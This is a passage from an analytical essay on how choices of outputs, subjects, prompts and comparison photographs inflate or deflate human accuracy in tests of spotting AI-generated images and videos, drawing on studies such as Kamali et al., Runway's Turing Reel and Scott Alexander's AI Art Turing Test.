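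For ImageNet, which contains many kinds of objects and animals, and FFHQ, which contains faces, the correlations were all within 0.04 of zero. For photographs of bedrooms they were 0.10 and 0.11. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, they were 0.06 with one network and 0.28 with the other. Stein and colleagues attributed these correlations to faults in the collections. Some of the bedroom "photographs" were computer renderings, which people correctly called fake. When the team removed the 6% of bedroom pictures that people most often called fake, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

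That last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because it removes pictures based on the same judgments that are being correlated, which would weaken almost any correlation, whatever its cause. Removing the renderings themselves would have been a fairer check. Even with the 6% removed, one of the CIFAR-10 correlations was still 0.22. The rarity score is also defined only for images that resemble others in the collection closely enough (between 70% and 93% of them), so the check probably missed the most unusual ones.

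Still, the results for objects and faces, which needed no removals, suggest that judges do not simply mistake the unusual for the fake. Unusual *generated* images may fool fewer people because of their poor quality. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* points out that a model has few examples of rare kinds of picture to learn from, so it is likely to make them badly. If so, truncation helps mainly by avoiding the pictures that the model makes worst.

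### A research team's own selection

Kamali and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on human curation, because they tested images they had picked and later unpicked images from the same prompts. Their results are for models from 2024.

The researchers worked to improve the images before choosing among them. For each real photograph, they wrote a prompt for a similar scene, then added details about clothing, setting and camera, along with words such as "hyper-realistic", until the results looked good enough. For Stable Diffusion, they also built software that redrew faces and hands. They generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450: 207 from Midjourney, 133 from Adobe's Firefly and 110 from Stable Diffusion.

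Keeping 450 of 3,000 images corresponds to the selection intensity of 1.55 calculated above only if the team ranked all the images by realism and kept the top 15%. The team also wanted examples of different kinds of mistake, so its selection was probably less strict. The images it kept still varied widely in how easy they were to detect. Before any exclusions, detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% on individual generated images and from 28% to 92% on the 149 photographs.

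The averages exclude every image with an accuracy above 90% as too easy. This removed 72 images, of which 68 were generated and only 4 were photographs. The imbalance is understandable, since a generated image can contain a mistake that proves it is fake, while a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real. But excluding the generated images that were easiest to identify makes the models look better. If those 68 images had an average accuracy of 95%, including them would raise the accuracy on generated images from 76% to about 79%.

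The study reports that people detected generated images more easily when the scene was more complex. Its own averages give this little support.

| Scene | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on photographs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 74.1% |

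Candid groups were the most complex scenes, yet people detected them only 0.7 points more often than portraits. Full-body pictures of one person were the easiest to detect, although the team considered them simpler than either kind of group. The last column adjusts for any general tendency to call a type of scene real or fake, and candid groups come second to last there too.

Kamali and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 72.4% to 72.9% for generated portraits, which makes even small differences look reliable. But their interval for all generated images is wider, at 74% to 77%, when it should be narrower because it is based on more images. The portrait interval probably reflects the huge number of answers and does not account for the much smaller number of pictures. With a new set of portraits and groups, the ranking of the scenes could easily change.

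The selection could also have hidden a real effect of complexity. The team found it hard to make pictures other than portraits without obvious mistakes. Stable Diffusion was so bad at groups that 75% of its images in the test were portraits, compared with 30% for the other two models. If the team threw out more failed groups than failed portraits, the remaining groups were an unusually good selection. The most convincing images fit the complexity claim better than the averages do. 16% of the generated portraits were among the tenth of images that were hardest to detect, compared with 3% of the posed groups.

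To compare the models fairly, Kamali and colleagues looked only at portraits. Accuracy was 76% for Midjourney, 74% for Stable Diffusion and 73% for Firefly.

### Mistakes that survived the selection

Kamali and colleagues sorted the giveaways in generated images into five types:

- Anatomical: extra fingers, or a neck that is too long.
- Stylistic: waxy skin, or lighting like a film scene.
- Functional: objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings, and garbled text.
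- Physical: shadows that point in different directions.
- Sociocultural: improbable behaviour, such as wearing a bathing suit to a funeral.

Among the 218 generated images that people recognized as generated less than 80% of the time, functional mistakes appeared in 59%, anatomical mistakes in 51% and stylistic mistakes in 39%. Physical mistakes appeared in only 20 of the images and sociocultural mistakes in 12.

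Average accuracy was almost the same for the three common types of mistake, at 64.1% for images with functional mistakes, 64.9% for stylistic and 65.0% for anatomical ones. But accuracy was between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, for 33% of the images with functional mistakes, compared with 21% for anatomical and 22% for stylistic mistakes. Many images contained more than one type. The team left out the images that people detected most easily, which probably removed the worst hands and faces, so the figures describe the subtler mistakes that remained.

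When people explained why they thought an image was generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional mistakes. People may look less carefully at guitar strings or shirt buttons than at hands. However, the comments also covered images that people detected easily, and they were sorted by GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI.

Functional mistakes also took the longest to notice. Accuracy on images that contained them was 55% after one second, compared with 59% for anatomical and 60% for stylistic mistakes. With unlimited time it improved by 18%, compared with 11% for the other two types. For one generated image, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty. Of all the generated images, 43% fooled most people who had one second to look, and 17% fooled most who had twenty seconds or more.

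Because the team had picked images that survived a first glance, its selection probably gained more with hurried judges than with patient ones.

### Running the same prompts again

In June 2024, Kamali and colleagues began a second phase to measure the effect of their own choices. They grouped the images they had kept into ten-percentage-point bands of detection accuracy and drew 39 at random from them. They then ran each image's prompt at least 11 more times and tested all 482 results.

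The kept images were more convincing than 408 of the 482 new ones, or just over 84%. In 35 of the 39 cases, the kept image beat the average of the new images from its prompt, and in 18 it beat all of them. If the kept images had been ordinary outputs, each would have had roughly a one in 13 chance of beating every new image from its prompt, and we would expect about 3 such cases.

The best of k attempts beats one further attempt with probability k/(k + 1), which is 83% for five attempts and 86% for six. The 84% therefore means that the kept images were about as convincing, on average, as a perfect judge's picks from five or six attempts per prompt.

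The gain was far from uniform. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on the kept images than on the new ones.

| Accuracy on the kept image | Gain from curation |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

The team grouped the images by how convincing they had turned out to be, which alone would produce much of the pattern. The 31-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much curation adds when people do it well.

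In a hypothetical uncurated collection, accuracy averages 76%, and half of its variation comes from the prompt and half from the luck of the seed. An image with an accuracy of 40% is 36 points below the average. On average, 18 of those points come from a good prompt and 18 from a lucky seed. New images from the same prompt keep only the prompt's advantage, so their accuracy averages 58%. The original image's accuracy is 18 points lower than theirs, even though nobody chose it for its realism.

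Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The even split between prompt and seed is an assumption, so we can't just subtract 18 from 31, but a large part of the 31 points could be luck rather than skill. Very little of that luck comes from who judged the images, because each kept image had received about 900 answers, enough to measure a typical image's accuracy to within a few points.

Regression to the mean cannot explain all of the difference, because it works in both directions. An uncurated image with an accuracy of 90% had an unlucky seed, so new images from its prompt should be *more* convincing than the original. But in the study, even the kept images with an accuracy above 80% were 4 points more convincing than the new ones. This suggests that curation had a real effect in every band, smaller than 31 points at the top of the table and larger than 4 at the bottom.

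The accuracy figures for the kept images came from the main phase, but those for the new images came from the second. If visitors in the second phase were slightly better at spotting generated images, or more inclined to call an image fake, the new images would look less convincing. This could account for a gain of 4 points, but hardly for one of 23 or 31.

The gain from curation also differed between models. It was 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. These differences are uncertain because there were only 39 prompts for all three models, and they depend partly on which bands each model's images came from. Another possible reason, suggested by the formula, is that choosing among outputs does not help if they all have the same flaw. Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney's pictures often had an artificial style that was hard to get rid of. Firefly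 tended to make people look unnaturally cheerful, but the team could get better expressions by trying again.

Kamali and colleagues conclude that the need for human curation limits how many convincing fakes anyone can produce. That was reasonable in 2024, but software can now rank hundreds of images without human help. Whether this removes the limit depends on how well the software predicts which images will fool people. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt, but an image can match perfectly and still look fake.

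The prompt also limits what curation can achieve. Across the 39 prompts, accuracy on the kept image correlated at 0.53 with average accuracy on the new images, and at 0.58 with accuracy on the most convincing new one. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American faculty member repeatedly gave convincing pictures, while a prompt for a family photo of a Persian astronaut with her husband and two toddlers kept producing images that people easily recognised as generated. Choosing the first prompt over the second can therefore make a model look much better.

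## Choosing subjects the model handles well

A company that publishes every clip its model makes can still choose what the model has to make. In the HYPE tests, judges made far more mistakes about lemons than about baseball players, so a test of only lemons would have flattered BigGAN even if every picture had been drawn at random. People who test video models make more such choices, because they also decide how long the clips run and whether the model starts from text or a picture.

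### Runway's test of five-second clips

A clear example is Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026. Runway, which sells video generators, tested whether people could distinguish clips made by its latest model, Gen-4.5, from real footage. It took real clips from Filmpac, a stock footage library, and gave Gen-4.5 the first frame of each to continue from. It cut all the clips to five seconds and matched their resolution. Each of 1,043 people judged 20 clips in random order, half of them real, with up to ten seconds to view each one. Runway generated every clip once and didn't edit or replace any, so nobody picked the best of several outputs.

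Viewers correctly identified clips as real or generated 57.1% of the time, with 58.0% accuracy on real clips and 56.1% on generated ones. Accuracy was between 58% and 65% for clips of people, but between 45% and 47% for animals and architecture, slightly worse than guessing. Runway could therefore have reported an accuracy as low as 45% or as high as 65% by testing only one kind of subject, without discarding any outputs.

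The 57.1% also depends on how many clips of each kind people saw, which Runway does not report. Runway says the clips came from five categories (faces, full-body movement, animals, nature and urban scenes), but it gives no result for nature. If the five were equally common, with the two human categories at 58% and 65% and animals and urban scenes at 45% and 47%, accuracy on nature would have to be about 70% to bring the average up to 57.1%. Nature would then be the easiest category to judge. If accuracy on nature was lower than that, the categories were not equally common. An even split between clips of people and clips of animals or urban scenes would have given an average of about 54%.

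### Could fewer than 10% tell the difference?

Runway's headline is that less than 10% of people could tell the difference, based on the 99 participants (9.5%) who got at least 15 of their 20 clips right. Runway chose 15 because someone who guesses would score that high only about 2% of the time, but people who do better than guessing often score below 15 too. The table shows how often people with different levels of true accuracy would get at least 15 right, assuming their answers are independent.

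| True accuracy | Chance of at least 15 right out of 20 | Expected number among 1,043 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% | 22 |
| 57.1% | 8.0% | 83 |
| 65% | 24.5% | 256 |
| 75% | 61.7% | 644 |

If all 1,043 participants had the same ability, with an accuracy of 57.1%, about 83 would still have reached 15. In fact, 99 did. The small excess is weak evidence that some people were better than others, but most of the 99 could have been lucky.

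The percentage also depends on the length of the test. With 100 clips per person, 59 right answers would be enough to rule out guessing by the same standard, and nearly 40% of people with an accuracy of 57.1% would get at least that many. The headline result would then be that four in ten could tell the difference, even with the same people and the same kind of clips.

As a group, the participants could tell the clips apart slightly better than by guessing. Over 20,860 answers, guessing would almost certainly have produced an overall accuracy within about a percentage point of 50%. But 20 clips were too few to show which participants could tell them apart.

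According to the method, people judged each clip separately, although the headline also mentions "two videos from the same frame", which suggests that they compared a real clip with its generated version. Direct comparison is usually easier. Under a standard model of such judgments, people who are right 57% of the time on single clips would pick the generated one from a pair about 60% of the time. *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) did use pairs. Its 36 participants compared generated clips with real amateur ones, some with sound, and reliably identified the generated ones. The different footage and the sound may have helped them as much as the comparison did.

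### What the clips left out

Runway says it selected examples "representative of content people often aim to generate", but doesn't explain how it knew what people aim to generate. Stock footage tends to show one clear subject in good light. None of the five categories was defined by a known difficulty, such as readable text or several people handling the same object, although a few clips may have included these by chance.

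The short clips also gave Gen-4.5 little opportunity to make the mistakes its developer already knew about. Runway (2025) listed three weaknesses when it announced the model. Effects sometimes come before their causes, as when a door opens before anyone presses the handle. Objects can vanish after something blocks them from view. Actions succeed too often, so a badly aimed kick still scores a goal. Viewers can notice these mistakes only if something happens in the clip, and very little happens in five seconds of a face or a building.

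Longer clips give a model more chances to go wrong. If each five-second stretch had a 20% chance of containing a visible mistake, independently of the others, a 30-second clip would contain at least one 74% of the time. The real rate could rise faster, because a video that starts from a real frame gradually drifts away from it. In *DF26*, a collection of real and generated clips of people speaking, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) note that this drift is greatest in the last frame. But they also used five-second clips, so their results don't show how much better people would be at telling real clips from generated ones if the clips were longer.

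The real first frame may have helped Gen-4.5 most. It already contained a believable face or street with the right lighting, so the model only had to make it move. A model that works from text has to generate all of this. Runway had released this picture-to-video feature the same week, so testing it was reasonable. But the company concludes that the average person cannot determine whether a video is AI-generated, a claim that would also cover long videos and scenes made from text alone.

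### Starting from a real frame or from text

Shykula and colleagues measured how much a real first frame helps. They had three freely available models recreate 271 real clips of one person speaking, both from each clip's first frame and from a written description of the scene. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged randomly drawn clips without sound. The table shows how often they recognised the generated clips.

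| Model | Made from text | Made from a real first frame |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 43% | 46% |
| LTX 2.3 | 45% | 25% |
| Wan 2.2 | 52% | 34% |
| All three together | 47% | 35% |

Starting from a real frame lowered detection accuracy by 12 points overall, with large drops for LTX and Wan. Accuracy rose slightly for HunyuanVideo, but this could be due to chance, since each figure is based on only about 100 answers. The volunteers called 24% of the real clips fake, compared with 25% of the LTX clips that began with a real frame. As Shykula and colleagues point out, we would expect this if people couldn't tell those clips from real footage.

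An earlier test seems to show the opposite, but it used a different model for each method. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found that 87 people recognised 79% of clips made from a picture but only 43% of those made from text. The text clips came from Google's Veo 3 and the picture clips from an earlier version of LTX, and Veo 3 may have been the better model. Five designers also made several candidates for each clip and kept the best, which could have helped one model more than the other.

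People recognised 79% of the picture-based clips from the older version of LTX in one test, and 25% of those from the newer version in another. The newer version may be much better, but the clips in the earlier test were also longer, at 8 to 12 seconds, and showed films, historical scenes and landscapes instead of a person talking. The two tests don't show how much each difference contributed.

Real material also makes generated still images more convincing. The Microsoft quiz run by Roca and colleagues included photographs in which software had replaced one object with a generated one. People judged fewer than half of these images correctly, probably because most of each picture was still a photograph. Of the images made entirely by diffusion models, only two were judged correctly less than 25% of the time, and Amazon's Titan made both from a guiding image as well as a prompt.

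### Two portrait tests with very different results

Tests limited to a single subject can still produce different results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports 54% accuracy on pictures of men and women, while *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* reports 85%. In both tests, people labelled one picture at a time on a website, and the generators used were available in 2025.

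| | Test with 54% accuracy | Test with 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Midjourney v7 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 |
| Prompts | Captions of photographs from the web | Written by the generator to recreate a photograph it was shown |
| Choice of outputs | Several runs per prompt, with the most realistic kept by hand | One image per photograph from each generator |
| Photographs | From CC12M, a collection of captioned web images | From FFHQ, a collection of faces |
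| Practice | None described | Four images with the answers |
| Judges | 165, mostly reached through personal and professional networks | 1,664, reached through online communities and social media |
| Accuracy on generated images | 52% | 85% |
| Accuracy on photographs | 56% | 86% |

The judges' ages cannot explain the gap. In the higher-scoring test, accuracy fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for those in their sixties, but even 66% is well above the 54% in the other test. The judges' devices also matter little, since people on computers did only 3.65 points better than people on phones. Pavão suspected that many judges in the lower-scoring test knew more about AI than most people, which should have raised their score.

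Picking the best outputs probably explains part of the 33-point gap on generated images. Pavão says the images are "the most convincing ones among several generations" and defends this by arguing that people who post such images also choose the best. In the last section's estimate for Stable Diffusion, keeping the best of five attempts gained about 15 points with a perfect judge and 8 with a mediocre one. If Midjourney v7's outputs vary about as much, selection would account for less than half of the gap.

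The gap on photographs is almost as large, at 30 points. Choosing better generated images does not change the photographs, but it can change how people judge them. Someone who expects a mixture but finds no obvious fakes may start to suspect real pictures. The photographs also came from different collections, and those from the web may have looked more like generated images.

Differences between the generators could account for several more points. On phones, people recognised 88% of the portraits from Imagen 3 and 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o, although both generators worked from the same 70 photographs. Portraits from Midjourney v7 could be harder to recognise than either, but that test did not include them.

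Practice may have helped too. Before the higher-scoring test, people saw one labelled image from each generator. If all of a generator's portraits have a similar finish, one example could reveal much about the rest. Participants most often said they relied on a painting-like appearance or on texture. On phones, those who named texture scored 4 points higher than those who did not, after adjusting for age, sex and the other cues they named.

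The prompts differed in a way that is harder to assess. Pavão's captions for Midjourney described simple scenes, such as a man walking through an airport, without specifying what the man looked like. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had to recreate a particular photograph as accurately as they could, and the extra demands may have led to more mistakes.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, a follow-up to the study that found the higher score, suggests that the score was high because the task was narrow and clean, with single portraits from a curated set. That may explain why accuracy was higher than in tests covering all sorts of fakes, but it hardly explains the gap between these two tests, because Pavão also showed single images from a small, curated set. The portraits were not trivially easy, since 19 AI models scored between 58% and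 93% on them in the follow-up.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving people the same four practice images and then showing them random Midjourney outputs alongside Pavão's hand-picked ones. With the generator and the practice kept the same, they could measure the effect of the selection.

### Microsoft's quiz

The Microsoft quiz, in which players got 62% of about 287,000 answers right, covered many more subjects. The answers date from August 2024. Each player saw 15 images drawn at random from about 350 photographs and 700 generated images. The generators included DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, two versions of Stable Diffusion and an older GAN that made faces.

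Roca and colleagues compare the players' 62% accuracy with flipping a coin, but there were about twice as many generated images as photographs. A player who called every image AI-generated would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the average player. Players did see some difference between the two kinds of image, since they correctly identified 63% of the generated images and about 60% of the photographs.

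The team says it wanted to show what generators typically produce and did not cherry-pick images to fool people. But it did not sample the generators' outputs at random. For each generator, it tried to include both easy images with visible mistakes and more challenging ones, in proportions that varied by generator. It therefore warns readers not to use the results to compare generators.

The 62% also depends on the balance of easy and hard images. Suppose people recognise 80% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones. If half of the images are easy, accuracy on generated images is 62.5%, but if only a quarter are, it drops to about 54%. Choosing a balance of both is still fairer than choosing only hard images.

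PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that people were most accurate when judging pictures of other people (65%) and least accurate with landscapes (59%). Roca and colleagues suggest that people are so good at recognising faces that they notice when something is wrong with one. Yet the GAN's faces were among the hardest images to judge, with accuracy below 50%, although GANs were the oldest kind of model in the quiz. The team thinks these faces were convincing because they looked like amateur snapshots, while newer models often produced images closer to studio portraits.

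### Short and long prompts

The wording of a prompt can also make a subject easier. In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2025) made images from short prompts, which were "photo of" followed by a single thing such as a sandwich, and from captions of about ten words. They used SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and Fooocus, a program they had set up to make photorealistic images. They drew the test images at random from more than 4,000, and 200 people each judged 60 of them, including 20 photographs.

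People recognised 74% of the images made from short prompts as AI-generated, and 85% of those made from long ones. Moeßner and Adel had predicted this, because each added detail is another requirement for the model to meet and may take the image further from the pictures the model was trained on. A prompt that asks only for a sandwich lets the model produce the kind of sandwich picture it makes best.

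But the captions probably changed the subject as well as the length. A caption is more likely than a single noun to describe several objects or someone doing something. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to compare short and long descriptions of the same scene. Kamali and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise steadily as scenes became more complex, which is another reason for caution.

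Even so, the 11-point difference suggests that drawing images at random does not stop the choice of prompts from biasing a test. If Moeßner and Adel had used only short prompts, people would have seemed noticeably worse at recognising generated images, even though nobody had hand-picked the outputs.

### No subject is easy for every model

Researchers sometimes choose subjects because models are good at them. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* used faces, pets, landscapes, architecture, art and cars, citing the progress GANs had made. Högemann, Betke and Thomas, in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested landscapes, buildings and interiors, and left out images containing text because their models could not produce it well enough. Such choices are understandable, but readers can learn little from the results about the subjects that were too difficult to include.

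It is harder to generalize about which subjects flatter models, because two earlier studies described by Högemann and colleagues reached opposite results. In 2024, Cooke and colleagues found that participants judged 46.6% of faces and 54.4% of landscapes correctly. In 2023, Lu and colleagues had found that participants did better on images of people (about 65%) than on landscapes (56.5%). A developer seeking an impressive result would have chosen faces based on the 2024 study but landscapes based on the 2023 study.

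Models also differ widely on the same subject. In the test by Högemann and colleagues, 104 participants recognised 63.7% of the generated images as generated, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The team selected just five images per model, so the exact figure for FLUX could easily change with other images. But the gap is large, and all five models made the same kinds of scene.

Shykula and colleagues found a similar spread for video. For clips of a person talking, made from text by commercial models, detection accuracy was 47.5% for Veo 3.1, 58.5% for Kling 3.0, 75.2% for Wan 2.6 and 76.5% for Grok Imagine. Of the seven generators in the collection, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a public leaderboard based on viewers' preferences, yet people recognised its clips as generated most often.

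The way a clip is made can also change which subjects are convincing. Sarfraz and colleagues tested a model that extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. People recognised its landscapes as generated 61% of the time, but its historical scenes only 32% of the time. Clips made from text were most often recognised when they imitated films. The study used only two clips for each combination of method and subject, so these rankings might not hold for new clips.

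In *REALIS* (2026), which compares 16 detectors of generated images, the generator affected detection more than the subject did. On a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, the average varied by about 0.31 between the seven generators but only 0.05 between subjects. Images from Kandinsky 5 were hard to detect whatever they showed, and those from a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were comparatively easy. Detectors can use traces that people don't see, so the subject may matter more to human judges, as it did in Runway's test.

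Faces gave Gen-4.5 more trouble than animals did, but the old GAN did best on faces. A list of generally difficult subjects would therefore not be enough to make a test fair. To find out whether a choice of subjects flatters a particular model, researchers have to test that model on the subjects they left out.

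## Choosing the human-made pictures and removing the giveaways

The human-made pictures in a test affect its score as much as the generated ones do. Suppose judges correctly identify 60% of the generated portraits and 80% of the photographs. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 70%. If the researchers replace the photographs with ones that judges identify only half the time, accuracy falls to 55%. The model seems to have improved, although its outputs are the same.

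Some photographs look more fake than others. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, asked one group of people whether 200 faces, half of them generated, were human or AI. Other groups rated the same faces on 14 qualities. After controlling for the other qualities, the study found that people were less likely to call a face human if it was smooth-skinned, attractive, symmetrical or memorable. Retouching usually smooths the skin, so people would probably mistake retouched portraits for AI more often than snapshots, although the study did not test this directly.

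Photographs can also contain oddities, such as strange accessories, that resemble a generator's mistakes. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, gave some participants a list of ten telltale features, such as mismatched earrings and distorted text, with a reminder under every picture. These participants recognised 69% of the generated faces, compared with 52% in a control group. But they recognised only 60% of the photographs, compared with 68% in the control group, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. They most often mentioned accessories that make no sense, and they did so almost as often for photographs as for generated faces.

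### The AI Art Turing Test

In 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to label fifty pictures as human-made or AI-generated, and about 11,000 took part. His post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% and a mean of 60.6%.

Alexander originally planned a test of forty pictures, half by humans and half by AI, with ten in each of four styles (Renaissance, 19th-century, modern or abstract, and digital). He received so many good AI submissions that he expanded the test to fifty pictures. His answer key lists 26 AI pictures and 24 human ones. Most of the AI pictures came from readers. He explained in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that he wanted proof that the human pictures were made by humans, such as a famous artist, a date before 2018 or preliminary sketches.

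Alexander discarded AI submissions with garbled text, misshapen hands or other deformities. He also avoided most pictures in the "house style" of OpenAI's DALL-E, which he thought everyone would recognise, and those with colour and lighting that few human artists would attempt. He avoided human works containing text, because legible writing was a strong sign of a human artist. He also left out human works with complicated poses, such as wrestlers, and pop art, because the models of the time did both badly. He disclosed all this alongside the results and said that his choices of both AI and human pictures made the test unrepresentative.

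He reports that people mistook the average AI picture for human work 40% of the time. Combined with the overall mean, this implies that they mistook about 39% of the human works for AI. Nearly half of all the mistakes were therefore about human-made pictures.

One of these was Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827), which 60% of participants called AI-generated. The temple bears the letters "OMHP", part of Homer's name in Greek, which look like gibberish to an English reader. Alexander noticed the lettering only after choosing the picture and kept it to see how many people it would mislead. A few participants also insisted that a 1515 painting of Christ had to be AI because the anatomy was so bad.

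A single picture like the Ingres makes little difference. If people had recognised it 80% of the time instead of 40%, the mean score would have risen by 0.8 points. With ten such pictures, the rise would have been eight points, which is most of the gap between Alexander's result and guessing.

Famous works can also raise the score, because anyone who knows Basquiat's skull or Klee's *Fire at Full Moon* can label it correctly without judging it. One commenter on the blog admitted to having recognised a painting.

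### Judging by style

Alexander warned participants not to assume that oil paintings were human-made and digital pictures were AI-generated, but many did anyway. After adjusting for the actual mix in each style, he found that if half the pictures in each style were human-made, people would call 75% of the 19th-century ones human but only 31% of the digital ones.

If people call 75% of the pictures in a group human-made when only half are, at least a quarter of the group must be mislabeled AI pictures, so their accuracy cannot exceed 75%. By the same reasoning, the limit for digital art was 81%.

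Participants judged every Impressionist picture to be human-made except Paul Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny*, the only one a human had painted.

Outside the test, style may be a reasonable clue. Someone who sees a glossy digital fantasy scene online has more reason to suspect AI than someone who sees a 19th-century landscape. Alexander made this clue almost useless by including similar numbers of human and AI pictures in each style. That was a sensible way to test whether people notice anything besides style, but it probably lowered their scores.

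### Is it fair to remove giveaways from both sides?

A giveaway is a visible feature that reveals whether an item is generated or human-made. Alexander's reason for removing them suggests the following defence of his test:

1. The test asks whether people can tell AI art from human art by its style and skill.
2. Someone who notices a sixth finger or a legible shop sign can answer without considering either.
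3. Alexander removed these giveaways from both sides, and chose good pictures on both sides.
4. The remaining differences are therefore in style and skill, and neither side has an unfair advantage.

Step 3 favors the models, because the giveaways he removed from the AI pictures were mostly the models' failures, and those he removed from the human pictures were things that people could do and models could not. Drawing a hand is part of an artist's skill, so a test that discards every badly drawn hand leaves out some of what it is supposed to measure, according to step 1.

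Suppose 40% of a model's pictures have an obvious fault, and people recognise 95% of those and 60% of the rest as AI-generated. Their accuracy on all the pictures is 74%, but on a test that leaves out the faulty ones it is 60%. If people also recognised 60% of the pictures from a second model that never makes obvious mistakes, the two models would get the same result on this test. Someone using it to choose between them would miss the most important difference.

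One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that in Alan Turing's original proposal, the human contestants know they are in a test. The equivalent for art would be to ask artists for work that people will recognise as human. They could then paint legible signs and tangled wrestlers, which Alexander left out.

A test can legitimately measure style alone if its conclusion is limited to style. Alexander keeps to this limit when he says that most people struggle to identify AI art from "subtle differences in style and quality", and adds that real life usually offers other clues. But he later goes further, writing that AI seems to be "good at art" and that many people cannot tell its work from that of some of the greatest artists in history.

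The second claim goes well beyond what the 60% score supports. Seven of the 24 human works were digital illustrations, including a sports car and a blue-haired anime character. People mistook human work for AI most often when it was digital art. To support a claim about great artists, Alexander would need to report the results for their paintings separately.

Giveaways are also hard to distinguish from style. A friend of Alexander's who makes digital art identified AI pictures that he had thought were well disguised. She objected to a ruined gateway because its ornaments didn't look like anything, even something worn down, and because it had a door on one side but not the other. These could count as faults, like a sixth finger, or as poor style, and Alexander could remove only the faults he noticed.

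Some participants evidently noticed more than he did. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Someone with 60% accuracy would almost never score that high, so these five were either much better than average or had looked some of the pictures up.

### How others reported the result

The newsletter Read Max complained that Alexander had "stacked the deck" by comparing the AI pictures most like human art with the human art most like AI pictures. It also noted that participants saw small digital copies of paintings. The Ingres, which hangs in the Louvre, is about 12 feet by 16, and no one would mistake the canvas itself for a generated image. The newsletter agreed that people find AI pictures hard to identify, but thought this too obvious to need a test.

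Some enthusiasts ignored the limits that Alexander had set out. Read Max quotes the podcaster Liron Shapira, who said the test "proves AI is creative", and the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who said that people who categorically dislike AI art are "literally wrong". Neither man, as quoted, mentions that the failures had been removed first.

Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*, explains that the test wasn't scientific and that participants saw only the "cream of the crop", but the headline omits both caveats.

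The headline refers to a question about participants' favourite pictures. The two most popular were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. Among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the top two were also AI-generated, as were five of the top ten.

These figures are weak evidence of a preference. Since 26 of the fifty pictures were AI-generated, ten chosen at random would include about five AI pictures, and the top two would both be AI-generated about a quarter of the time. Alexander also points out that most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist, a style in which the test had only one human work. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and six of the top ten.

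### Faces that look more real than photographs

Tests with faces raise the same questions about selection. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested faces from StyleGAN2, a successor to the StyleGAN model in the HYPE tests. Their 315 participants each labelled 128 faces, half of them real, and were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

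In *Synthetic faces*, an earlier report of the experiment, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) describe selecting 400 generated faces of various ages, genders and races. For each one, they used a neural network to find the most similar photographs in FFHQ, the collection of faces used to train StyleGAN2. They then picked a match by hand, avoiding photographs with complex backgrounds or other people. They also left out generated faces with obvious mistakes.

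Matching stops judges from using irrelevant differences, such as one group smiling more. But it also made the task harder, because participants had to distinguish generated faces from the real faces most like them rather than from ordinary photographs.

Miller and colleagues reanalysed the answers by race. People judged White faces to be human 69.5% of the time when the faces were generated and 52.2% of the time when they were photographs. For other faces, the two figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. The team then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human. Their overall accuracy was about 43%, worse than guessing. Miller and colleagues call this effect "hyperrealism".

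Their explanation is that StyleGAN2 tends to produce average-looking faces, especially White ones, because about 69% of its training photographs showed White people. The ratings support part of this. Generated faces seemed more average, familiar, attractive and well-proportioned than real ones, and less memorable. People often took good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, but in this set they were signs of AI. A computer program using all 14 ratings identified 94% of the faces correctly, so the ratings contained enough information to tell most of the faces apart.

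However, people may still remember a face that seems forgettable. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* found that people remembered AI faces better than human ones in a memory test.

### Random faces from the same generator

Miller and colleagues argue that the selection could not have produced the hyperrealism, because the same screening applied to faces of every race and the effect appeared only for White faces. They also defend the screening as realistic, since people who use generated faces, including fraudsters, reject the flawed ones.

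The comparison between races shows that screening alone is not enough to make generated faces look more real than photographs, but screening may still be necessary for generated White faces to do so.

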